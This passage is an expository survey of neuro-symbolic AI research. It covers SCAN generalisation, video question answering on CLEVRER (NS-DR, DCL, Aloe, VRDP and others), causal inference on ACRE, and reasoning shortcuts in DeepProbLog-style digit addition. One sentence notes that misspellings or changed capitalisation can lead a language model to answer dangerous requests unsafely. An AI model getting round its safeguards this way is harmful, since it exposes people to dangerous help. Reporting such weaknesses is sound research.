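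Pretrained language models have been trained on far more word combinations than any network trained on SCAN alone, but two models of moderate size still did not solve the test. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on SCAN's shorter commands. On longer commands, the models scored 11.9% and 18.4%, about the same as the recurrent networks of 2017. On "turn left", they scored 69.0% and 78.1%, lower than those networks.

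Fu and Liu then rewarded the models for whole correct answers instead of training them to imitate the answers symbol by symbol. This raised the best scores on longer commands to 23.4% and 22.7%. The models trained by imitation had tended to fall back on familiar patterns when given a new combination, and the rewards reduced this tendency. Both models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, whose performance cannot be inferred from these scores. Still, the results show that billions of parameters and broad pretraining do not by themselves guarantee high scores.

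*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small two-layer transformers scored zero on "jump" under all four training schedules it tried. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to networks and attributes their progress to scale combined with the right incentives and practice. It also notes that a misspelling or changed capitalisation can still lead a large language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which would not happen if the model applied a rule to the meaning of the words.

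For hybrids, how much training data they save may matter more than whether networks can generalise at all. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks, so built-in structure still affected data efficiency even where scale was enough for generalisation. They could control which combinations occurred in training only because they had generated the tasks themselves. With real-world data, the underlying elements are mostly unknown, so researchers usually can't tell whether the training examples cover them.

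## Videos of colliding objects: hybrids against an attention network

The Concept Learner's fixed operations gave it a large lead on still pictures when training data were scarce. Questions about moving objects also require predicting how the objects will move, which filtering and counting cannot do. In 2020, a team at DeepMind built a network with no programs and no executor that beat two hybrids on such questions by a wide margin. A year later, researchers who had helped to build those hybrids responded with a system that had the laws of motion built in.

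### Four kinds of question about a video

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,000 five-second videos, half of them for training, in which CLEVR's solids move onto a tabletop, collide and leave. A physics engine computed seven seconds of motion for each video, and the last two were hidden so that models could be asked what happens next. All objects are the same size, and no two in a video have the same combination of colour, material and shape.

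| Type | Example | Number of questions | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | 219,918 | 29.2 |
| Explanatory | Which of these is responsible for the collision between the cube and the sphere? | 33,811 | 8.1 |
| Predictive | What will happen next? | 14,298 | 25.5 |
| Counterfactual | Without the grey object, which event will happen? | 37,253 | 10.3 |

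Descriptive questions have one-word answers. Other questions list up to four options, and a system must judge every option correctly to get the question right. A video version of MAC, an end-to-end network, scored 85.6% on descriptive questions but 13.7% on counterfactual ones. Adding the objects' outlines and attributes to its input raised its counterfactual score to 25.1%.

### How NS-DR and DCL answer a counterfactual question

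Yi and colleagues presented a hybrid called NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning) together with the dataset. Suppose the question is "Without the grey object, which event will happen?" and one option is "The cube collides with the red object." NS-DR judges the option in four steps:

1. A detector outlines the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. A neural network called PropNet predicts how the objects would move if the grey one were absent. It treats objects as points in a graph, passes information along the links between them, and computes where each will be in the next frame. Each prediction becomes the input for the next one.
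3. A parser translates the question and the option into two programs.
4. The executor runs the option's program on the predicted events, looking for a collision between the cube and the red object. The question's program turns the result into a yes or no.

The Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL) extends the Concept Learner's design to videos (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021, *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*). It links the boxes around an object in successive frames into a track, and it recognises "red" and "collision" by comparing tracks with concept embeddings. To predict what would happen without the grey object, DCL deletes that object's point and links from PropNet's graph. PropNet then starts from the first three sampled frames and predicts the position of each remaining object, along with an image patch showing its appearance. DCL pastes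 these patches into new frames and looks for collisions there, using the same concept embedding as for the real video. Answers to counterfactual questions can therefore help to train the concept "collision" without collision labels.

NS-DR needed collision labels, 1,000 questions with their programs, and 4,000 frames labelled with object outlines and attributes. DCL needed the 1,000 programs and a pretrained object detector, but no attribute or collision labels. It did better than NS-DR on every type of question, but scored only 46.5% on counterfactual questions.

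DCL's weak part was probably its neural prediction of motion. It recognised colours, shapes and materials with more than 99% accuracy and collisions with 96.9%. When Chen and colleagues also trained it with labels for attributes and collisions, its counterfactual score rose by only 0.4 points. DCL scored 82.0% on predictive questions, where PropNet has to predict only the two seconds after the video ends. For a counterfactual question, PropNet has to simulate the whole video from the beginning, so a small error in one object's path can produce a false collision or miss a real one, which makes everything after it wrong too.

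### Aloe, a network without programs

Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) described the DeepMind network, Aloe, in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*. Aloe has no parser, no executor and no separate predictor of motion.

Aloe's first component is MONet, a network that learns without labels to divide a picture into at most eight parts, roughly one per object. MONet describes each part with 16 numbers. Aloe takes 25 frames from a video, which gives 200 of these descriptions, and joins them with the words of the question into one sequence.

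A transformer then processes the sequence by self-attention. In each of its 28 layers, it computes how relevant the other items are to each item, then updates that item with a mixture of their contents weighted by relevance. The description of a cube in one frame can draw directly on the same cube in a later frame, on a cylinder that comes near it, or on the word "cube". One extra item in the sequence gathers the information for the answer.

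During training, Aloe also has to fill in missing objects. The system hides one object description in each frame, and the transformer must reconstruct it from everything else. The quantity that training minimises is

answer error + λ · Σ ‖f(μ′) − μ‖²

where μ is the hidden description, μ′ is the transformer's output in its place, f is a learned linear function, and the sum is over the hidden objects. The weight λ was 0.01 for CLEVRER. This task needs no labels, and a network that has learned how objects move will do better at it.

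| System | Descriptive (%) | Explanatory (%) | Predictive (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Labels besides answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with object information | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 | outlines, attributes |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 | outlines, attributes, collisions, programs |
| DCL | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 | programs, plus a pretrained detector |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 | none |

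All-or-nothing scoring inflates Aloe's 29-point lead on counterfactual questions. When each option is scored separately, Aloe still leads DCL, but by 11 points, with 91.4% against 80.4% (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*). *Think before You Simulate* (2025) counts 33,051 options for the 9,333 counterfactual questions in the validation set, or about 3.5 each. If errors were independent, 80.4% per option would give about 46% per question, and 91.4% about 73%.

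Aloe also matched the best earlier models with 40% fewer labelled questions and answers, though it was still trained to fill in hidden objects on all the training videos. With half of the labelled data, it scored 37% on counterfactual questions with this training and 13%, barely above guessing, without it. Aloe therefore needed fewer labels largely because it also learned from unlabelled video. This approach is useful where videos are easier to obtain than answers, but it requires a large supply of similar videos.

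### Object structure without symbolic execution

Ding, Hill and colleagues replaced or removed parts of Aloe one at a time.

| Version | Descriptive (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Aloe | 94.0 | 75.6 |
| No practice with hidden objects | 91.0 | 68.7 |
| Attention within frames, then between whole frames | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| Image features instead of objects | 74.9 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary layers instead of self-attention | 45.4 | 9.9 |

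The fourth row separates two things that hybrids usually combine, a list of objects and a program that runs on it. Aloe has only the list. When it was given a grid of image features instead of objects, it lost 43 points on counterfactual questions, even though the network that computed those features was pretrained on CLEVR. Dividing the scene into objects can therefore account for a large part of the benefit that people might credit to symbolic reasoning.

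A list of objects helps only if the network can use it. MAC scored only 25.1% with object information, and the 2019 experiments on still pictures had shown that competing models could do worse with object features than without them. Aloe without self-attention did no better than guessing, even though it had more adjustable weights (20 million against 15 million). Grouping the objects by frame lowered the score by 20 points, possibly because the network could then link a cube to itself in a later frame only through a summary that mixed it with everything else in the picture.

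The comparison shows that a network can reach 75.6% on counterfactual questions without symbolic execution, if it has objects, self-attention and 10,000 videos of the same kind of scene. It does not show that an executor is useless, because no version of Aloe had one. The executors probably did not cause the hybrids' low counterfactual scores, since they could only use the collisions that PropNet predicted.

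### Counterfactual questions with easy answers

Many of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions need no counterfactual reasoning. Ding, Hill and colleagues found that about 47% of them ask about removing an object that never hits anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the rest, about 45% have the same answer with or without the removal. A system that ignored the removal and correctly reported what happened in the video would therefore score about 71%, far more than NS-DR or DCL, which tried to recompute the motion and often got it wrong.

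On the remaining 29%, Aloe scored 59.8%, well above chance, which suggests that it had learned something about what would happen in altered scenes. The researchers did not report the hybrids' scores on these questions, so we don't know how Aloe compares with them on genuine counterfactual reasoning.

### Finding causes in six pictures

Aloe needed little adaptation to do well on a second test, *ACRE* (2021). The test is based on an experiment in which children see a machine light up when certain objects, called Blickets, are placed on it. Each problem shows six pictures of CLEVR-style objects on such a machine, lit or unlit, and asks whether a new combination would light it. The answer can be "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Which objects are Blickets changes from problem to problem, so memorising them does not help.

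The hardest problems can't be solved just by noticing which objects are present when the machine lights. Suppose a cube and a sphere light the machine together, and the sphere also lights it alone. The cube has never been on an unlit machine, but the sphere is enough to explain both results, so we can't tell whether the cube would light the machine by itself. Psychologists call this backward blocking.

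Ding, Hill and colleagues used the settings from another dataset without further tuning. When the number of lit machines in the six pictures differed between training and test, Aloe scored 93.9% and NS-OPT, the best hybrid, scored 67.4%. When the test contained new combinations of visual features, the scores were 91.8% and 69.0%. Most of Aloe's lead came from backward blocking, where it scored 94.5% in the first test and NS-OPT scored 16.1%. But in the same test, NS-OPT was ahead on problems that require combining evidence from several pictures, by 88.4% to 71.2%.

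So an explicit symbolic part did not guarantee sound causal inference, and a network without one could learn it from examples. But ACRE is a small artificial world where the machine follows one rule, and Aloe could learn that rule from many training problems.

### VRDP, a hybrid with a physics engine

Ding, Chen and colleagues responded with another hybrid, VRDP (Visual Reasoning with Differentiable Physics). They kept DCL's parser, concept embeddings and executor, but replaced its learned predictor of motion with a simulator that follows the laws of mechanics.

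VRDP first extracts the objects' tracks from the video. It then looks for the starting positions, speeds, masses and other physical quantities that minimise the sum of squared distances between the simulated and observed tracks. The simulator is differentiable, so VRDP can use gradients to adjust these quantities. To answer a counterfactual question about removing an object, it runs the simulation again without that object.

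When two objects collide, the simulator changes the first one's velocity along the line of impact by an amount of size

(1 + r₁r₂) · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · u

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r₁ and r₂ describe how well the objects bounce, and u is the speed at which they approach each other. Suppose the first object moves at speed 1 towards a resting object, and r₁r₂ is 1. If the masses are equal, the change is 1 and the first object stops. If the resting object is five times as heavy, the change is 1.67, so the first object bounces back at 0.67. PropNet would have to learn such differences from examples.

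| System | Descriptive (%) | Explanatory (%) | Predictive (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| VRDP, objects found without labels | 89.8 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| VRDP, trained detector | 91.5 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| VRDP, trained detector and attribute labels | 93.4 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 84.3 |

With the same kind of detector as DCL, VRDP scored 34 points more on counterfactual questions, which supports the diagnosis that DCL's main weakness was predicting motion. When VRDP and Aloe both had to find objects without labels, they tied on counterfactual questions and Aloe did better on the rest. VRDP outperformed Aloe only with a detector trained on 4,000 annotated frames, and every version of VRDP used 1,000 labelled programs to learn to parse questions.

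The evidence for VRDP is strongest when training data are limited. With 20% of the training set, its counterfactual accuracy was more than five times Aloe's, which must therefore have been below 19%, not far above guessing. VRDP's simulator already contains the rules of motion, so VRDP can estimate the remaining quantities from a single video. Even with correct rules, it needed to fit these quantities in stages, starting with speeds and positions before the first collision, and then masses and bounciness over longer and longer stretches of video. When Ding, Chen and colleagues fitted all the quantities at once, the best version's counterfactual score dropped from 84.3% to 49.6%.

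The researchers also taught the systems the words "heavier" and "lighter" from 25 videos, with questions such as what would happen if the blue sphere were much heavier. VRDP scored 75.6%, Aloe 26.7% and MAC 22.0%. The gap is large, but much of the new concept was already built into VRDP, because its simulator has a value for mass that it can change. The researchers had also generated the correct answers by multiplying the mass by five, the same factor that VRDP's simulation used.

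CLEVRER suits VRDP more generally, since a physics engine made the videos and VRDP contains a similar one. On recordings of real billiards, VRDP still answered 80.6% of questions correctly, against 72.2% for the best purely neural predictor of motion, though the test set had only five videos. *Think before You Simulate* finds that physics simulation often produces errors even on CLEVRER. It adds more symbolic reasoning around the simulation, which raised accuracy on predictive questions by 9.3 points for NS-DR but only 1.0 for VRDP.

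### Vision-language models in 2026

Large vision-language models, which learn from vast collections of pictures, videos and text, can attempt CLEVRER's questions without training on the dataset. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on 1,000 validation videos, leaving out the descriptive questions, and built a hybrid, also called PhysMind. The same group later presented a second hybrid, ATW, in *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

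| System | Explanatory (%) | Predictive (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 53.2 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind (with Gemini 3 Flash) | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| ATW (with Gemini 3 Flash) | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better on counterfactual questions than DCL had in 2021, and much worse than Aloe or VRDP. But GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage, because it was given only eight frames of each video and was tested without training on the task, while Aloe had been trained on 10,000 CLEVRER videos. Such models were also improving quickly. GPT-4o had scored only 15.6%, and models stronger than GPT-5.5 have come out since.

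PhysMind and ATW give a vision-language model a physics simulator. Specialised networks outline and track the objects and reconstruct their shapes. Each system then fits quantities such as friction and mass to the observed motion, much as VRDP does. The language model selects which object to remove and what to check when the simulation runs again. ATW can also revise its reconstruction if the simulated motion does not match the video. Neither system was trained on CLEVRER, but ATW equalled Aloe's counterfactual score, although on a different set of videos.

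In these systems, unlike in Aloe, execution made the larger difference. When Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the objects' outlines, tracks and geometry, its overall accuracy on 100 scenes rose only from 35.4% to 42.1%. When it could also build a simulation and run it once, accuracy reached 75.4%, and the counterfactual score rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. When Yang and colleagues gave PhysMind the fitted tracks but did not let it run the simulation, its counterfactual score fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its predictive score hardly changed.

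The two sets of results are compatible. Aloe could learn from thousands of similar videos how objects affect one another, so a list of objects was enough. A general model without that training has the list but no reliable way to compute what would happen if one object were missing. The execution that helps here computes motion, unlike the filtering and counting in the Concept Learner.

The simulations make errors easier to trace. Yang and colleagues assigned each of PhysMind's 117 mistakes on 100 scenes to the first step that had visibly gone wrong. About 92% arose while the system was reconstructing the scene or fitting its motion. Aloe provides only attention weights, which Ding, Hill and colleagues concede are harder to interpret than a hybrid's explicit steps.

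Training on CLEVRER can also make small vision-language models much better at it. According to *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), one such model judged 90.6% of single options correctly when it answered directly, but 73.9% when it had learned to write out its reasoning in a mixture of styles. Unlike with executed steps, nothing forces the answer to follow from written ones. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters gained 19 points on 105 counterfactual questions after reinforcement learning on CLEVRER when it saw the videos, and 20 points when it did not. Such gains can come from learning the answer format or which answers are common.

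Outside CLEVRER, the simulators' advantage varies. On ContPhy, a test with fluids, cloth and other materials, ATW scored 70.6% and GPT-5.5 67.0%, but GPT-5.5 did better on counterfactual questions. On Physion++, where the task is to predict whether two objects will touch, PhysMind scored 59.6%, GPT-5.5 58.1% and guessing 49.0%. ATW led by 71.7% to 43.3% on 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars. Counterfactual questions remain difficult for language models working alone. On the hardest part of *DMC-CF* (2026), where a question makes several counterfactual assumptions at once, the best closed models reached only about 50%.

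## Adding handwritten digits: correct sums from wrong concepts

The Concept Learner learned "red" and "cube" from the answers to questions, and it recognised them almost perfectly on CLEVR. But a hybrid trained this way can also learn to give correct answers from concepts that are all wrong. Adding handwritten digits is a useful task for studying this problem because it is small enough to work out exactly which wrong concepts still give the right answer.

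### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language in which logical rules can use the outputs of neural networks as probabilities. One of the paper's tests, now known as MNIST addition, uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, such as images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8. The individual digits have no labels, so the system has to learn what a 3 looks like from the sums alone.

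The DeepProbLog program for this task has two lines. One declares a neural network, the digit classifier, which gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other defines addition:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2`

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z equals N1 + N2. To find the probability of a sum s, the system adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it:

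P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all a and b with a + b = s

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first image shows the digit a, and p₂(b) is the probability that the second shows b.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, has an example with images of a 0 and a 1 and the label 1. Suppose the classifier gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Only two pairs of digits add up to 1, so the probability of the correct sum is

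0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to raise this number. The pair "0, then 1" contributes 0.48 of the 0.50, or 96%. DeepProbLog uses a softmax output layer, so the correction is the same as if a person had labelled the first image "96% likely to be a 0, 4% likely to be a 1". The addition rule therefore turns one label for the sum into approximate labels for both digits.

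These approximate labels depend on which digits the classifier already favours. Suppose the two probabilities for each image had been swapped at the start, so that the classifier mistook the 0 for a 1 and the 1 for a 0. The correct sum would still have had a probability of 0.50, and training would have pushed the predictions for both images just as strongly towards the wrong digits. Only other examples, such as two images of a 0 with the label 0, can correct this error.

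Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the standard type of network for images, which received both images together and chose among the 19 possible sums. According to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers worked, DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher accuracy. One likely reason is that the convolutional network has to learn from examples that "3 and 5" and "4 and 4" have the same sum. Its training examples are also spread very unevenly across the sums, because ten of the 100 ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 but only one adds up to 0. DeepProbLog's classifier can learn about the digit 0 from any pair that contains a 0.

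The digit classifier is also reusable. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that the system can add multi-digit numbers without further training. The plain network has no output for a sum such as 63.

As with the Concept Learner's programmed counting, part of DeepProbLog's advantage comes from not having to learn the operation.

### Four ways to train with rules

DeepProbLog is one of several methods that use rules as a training signal. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three others.

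| Method | How the rules affect training | Are the rules also used to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | training raises the total probability of all concepts that fit the answer | yes |
| Semantic loss | a penalty grows as the network gives less probability to concepts that fit the answer | no |
| Logic tensor networks | training raises the degree to which the rules hold, in a "fuzzy" logic where statements can be partly true | yes |
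| Abductive learning | the system finds the concepts closest to its guess that fit the answer, and trains on them as if they were labels | yes |

Suppose the label is 9 and the classifier's best guess is two 4s. DeepProbLog would train on all ten pairs that add up to 9, weighting each by its current probability. Abductive learning would pick a single nearby pair, such as 4 and 5, and train on that.

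DeepProbLog computes a sum that can have exponentially many terms, although it often reduces them by rewriting the rules more compactly. Logic tensor networks and abductive learning avoid this sum but get stuck in poor solutions more easily. Semantic loss takes little compute to use after training because the network then answers without the rules, but for the same reason its answers are not guaranteed to obey them.

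However, when the network is certain of its concepts, all four methods draw the same conclusions from them. If the network is certain of wrong concepts that satisfy the rules in one method, those concepts also satisfy the rules in the other three, so changing the method does not remove them.

### When the sums determine the digits

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut by separating the true concepts from those that the system assigns. Let g stand for the true concepts in an example, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. For a 3 and a 5, g is (3, 5) and β(g) is 8. Let α describe what the system has learned, so that α(g) is the set of concepts it assigns when the true ones are g. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

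- α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

A system with such a mapping scores perfectly in training, so more examples of the same kind produce no errors that would correct the mapping.

The number of shortcuts depends partly on which mappings the network can learn. Suppose a single network receives both images together and can assign any pair of digits to any other pair. It could then label a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, or as a 5 and a 3. Even if all 100 ordered pairs occur in training, more than 10^78 different mappings give the correct sum for every pair.

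DeepProbLog instead applies the same classifier to each image separately. Let f(a) be the digit that it assigns to images of the digit a. If the training data contain pairs of equal digits, correct sums require

f(a) + f(a) = 2a, and therefore f(a) = a

Ten such pairs, from "0 and 0" to "9 and 9", are enough to determine the correct label for every digit. Standard MNIST addition includes all ten, so it has no reasoning shortcuts for this kind of classifier.

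Wang, Tsamoura and Roth give a general version of this argument, which Marconato and colleagues review. It assumes that one classifier labels each image separately and is capable of learning the right labels. The rule must also give a different answer for each concept when every image shows that concept, as addition does for 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on. Under these conditions, the error on the concepts goes to zero as the error on the answers does, though the guarantee gets weaker as the number of images per answer grows.

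### Every sum right and every digit wrong

Now suppose that every training pair contains one even and one odd digit, and that all such pairs occur. Pairs of equal digits are missing, so the previous argument no longer applies. For any even digit e and odd digit o, correct sums require

f(e) + f(o) = e + o, or f(e) − e = o − f(o)

The left side depends only on the even digit and the right side only on the odd one. Since every even digit occurs with every odd one, both sides must equal the same number t for all of them. The classifier must label every even digit t too high and every odd digit t too low. Labels can only run from 0 to 9, which leaves two possibilities. Either t = 0 and every digit is right, or t = 1 and every digit is wrong:

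| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned label | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

With these labels, the system classifies a 4 as a 5 and a 7 as a 6, and the sum is still 11. Its accuracy is 100% on sums and 0% on digits.

If we swap the classifier's outputs for 0 and 1, for 2 and 3, and so on, the probability of every odd sum stays the same. A classifier whose output layer starts with random weights should therefore learn the swapped labels as often as the correct ones.

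The mistake shows up when the system gets a new kind of pair. It labels a 4 and a 6 as a 5 and a 7, so it answers 12 instead of 10. Its answer is two too high for any two even digits and two too low for any two odd digits. The hybrid has an exact rule for addition but still fails on new combinations of familiar digits, which hybrids are supposed to handle well.

In this case, adding a single training pair of two 4s with the label 8 fixes the problem. The pair forces f(4) to be 4, so t must be 0 and all the other digits get their correct values too. Labelling one digit would do the same. The combinations in the training data can therefore matter more than the number of examples.

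Some shortcuts merge digits that look quite different, rather than just swapping their labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives an example in which the only training pairs are "0 and 6" and "2 and 8". A classifier can label both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get the correct sums of 6 and 10. People could repair swapped labels after training by comparing them with a few labelled images and renaming them, but renaming cannot separate merged digits.

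### Answers that contain less information

Even a complete set of pairs does not help if the answers give too little information about the digits. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the task in which the label gives only the parity of the sum (odd or even). A classifier can label every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right, although it has eight of the ten digits wrong.

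When the label gives only the parity of the sum, pairs of equal digits don't help identify the digits because their sums are always even. The classifier gets every answer right if it keeps the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. Either way, it has five choices for each of the ten digits, so 2 × 5^10, or 19,531,250, mappings get every answer right. All of them except the correct mapping are shortcuts. There are no shortcuts when the same classifier is trained on the same images with the full sums as labels.

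The problem is harder when the system must also learn the rule, as in many concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a task where the system must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training pairs contain two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A system can learn to label each even digit 0 and each odd digit 1, then subtract the second label from the first. This works for every training pair, but both the concepts and the rule are wrong, and an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1 instead of 1. In their experiments, popular remedies for ordinary shortcuts often failed to fix this.

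### Pedestrians represented as red lights

Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labelled with the actions open to the driver. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The system learns both concepts from the correct actions alone. It can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should, because both require stopping.

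Collecting images with every combination of pedestrians and lights does not help. The rule treats the two concepts as interchangeable, so the right and wrong concepts lead to the same action in every image. This happens even though the rule is correct and complete and the labels contain no errors.

This shortcut does no harm if people only want correct actions under the original rule, and Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts do not make hybrids unusable. Problems arise when people rely on the concepts themselves. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation gives a red light as the reason. If engineers reused the concepts in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road.

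Formal verification has the same weakness. Engineers may prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the car stops for real pedestrians if the concept responds to something else.

### How common are shortcuts?

Researchers have measured both how many shortcuts a task allows and how accurately trained systems identify the concepts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) counted the possible shortcuts in eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of tests made for studying them. They first allowed the system to use one label for several concepts, then required it to use each label exactly once.

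| Task | Subject | Shortcuts, labels may repeat | Shortcuts, each label used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | digits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | digits | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | digits | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | digits | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | visual logic | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | visual logic | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

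MNIST-Half uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine the labels for 0 and 1. If the classifier labels 2 as x, it must label 3 as 5 − x and 4 as 6 − x. All three labels are between 0 and 4 only if x is 2, 3 or 4. The correct value is 2, and the other two give shortcuts. Each shortcut uses some label twice, so requiring the classifier to use every label once excludes both.

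All eight tasks allow shortcuts if labels may repeat. The search stopped at 10,000 shortcuts, so the largest counts may be too low. For the driving and visual logic tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples per task, and they reduced the number of concepts in Kandinsky. The full training data might exclude many of the shortcuts they found.

Trained systems do learn wrong concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained four kinds of hybrid on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of MNIST addition with a restricted set of pairs. Without any remedy, the hybrids labelled 3% to 13% of the digits correctly, about as well as guessing. On Kand-Logic, where the concepts are three shapes and three colours, three of these hybrids got 35% to 39% of the concepts right, compared with about 33% for guessing. The hybrids had mostly merged concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, they left between two thirds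 and four fifths of the labels unused, so renaming the labels afterwards would not have helped much.

### Checking a task in advance

It would be useful to know before training whether a task allows any shortcuts, but Takemura and colleagues proved that this question is coNP-complete. Once someone finds a shortcut, they can quickly confirm it by checking that it satisfies all the rules. Proving that a task has none requires ruling out every alternative mapping, and no known method can always do this in time polynomial in the size of the task.

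Takemura and colleagues' proof starts from another coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. They turn any formula into a learning task in which each shortcut corresponds to an assignment that makes the formula true. The task is free of shortcuts exactly when no such assignment exists, so a fast general test for shortcuts would also be a fast way to decide whether a formula is always false.

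A simpler check that only swaps two labels is not enough. For example, three concepts might have the labels 0, 1 and 2, and a rule that each label must be one higher than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks the rule, but moving all three up by one does not.

Checking is practical for tasks of the present size, despite its worst-case hardness. On all eight benchmarks, the researchers' search finished in about half a second or less. When it found shortcuts, a second program tried to remove them by specifying the meaning of one output at a time. One or two outputs were enough for each of the four tasks with digits, but BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its outputs specified. On SDD-OIA, the program still failed after 100 attempts.

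### Remedies and what they assume

Marconato and colleagues review the main remedies. Each adds information missing from the answers and the original rules, and works only under certain conditions.

| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | people label some concepts directly | the labels cover enough combinations of concepts |
| Extra rules | people add a rule that separates confusable concepts | such a rule exists and people know it |
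| Several tasks | the system learns different answers from the same concepts | labels exist for every task, and together they separate the concepts |
| Abductive learning | the system trains on the nearest concepts that fit the answer | a suitable measure of "nearest" is available |
| Reconstruction | the system must redraw the image from its concepts | different concepts look different and are easy to isolate |
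| Contrastive learning | altered copies of an image must get the same concepts, and other images different ones | the alterations do not change the meaning |
| Entropy bonus | training rewards the use of many different concepts | a wide spread of concepts is closer to the truth |
| Smoothing | training prevents very confident concepts | the shortcuts depend on confident concepts |
| Separate processing | the network handles each object on its own | the system can isolate the objects |
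| Prototypes | the system compares images with a few labelled examples | images of the same concept form separate clusters |

Several of these only prevent the system from merging concepts. Reconstruction would exclude the classifier that labels both 0 and 6 as 3, because that label doesn't specify whether to redraw a 0 or a 6. It would still allow the swapped labels in the even-and-odd task, since each digit has its own label.

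Adding a second task can help with swapped labels. If the system also has to give the product, the even-and-odd shortcut fails, because 4 and 7 multiply to 28 but their wrong labels, 5 and 6, multiply to 30. Even with both tasks, some training sets allow swapped labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a small set that contains only "4 and 5" and "3 and 2". A classifier that labels every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20, although the paper states that sums and products together leave only the correct labels. To rule out this swap, at least one of the two digits must also appear with another partner.

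Engineers can't always add extra rules. For the car, they could add that red and green lights never appear together, which helps to separate red lights from pedestrians if the data include pedestrians at green lights. But they can't add a rule to addition without changing what addition means.

These remedies have achieved less on more realistic tasks. According to Marconato and colleagues' summary of published results, researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts.

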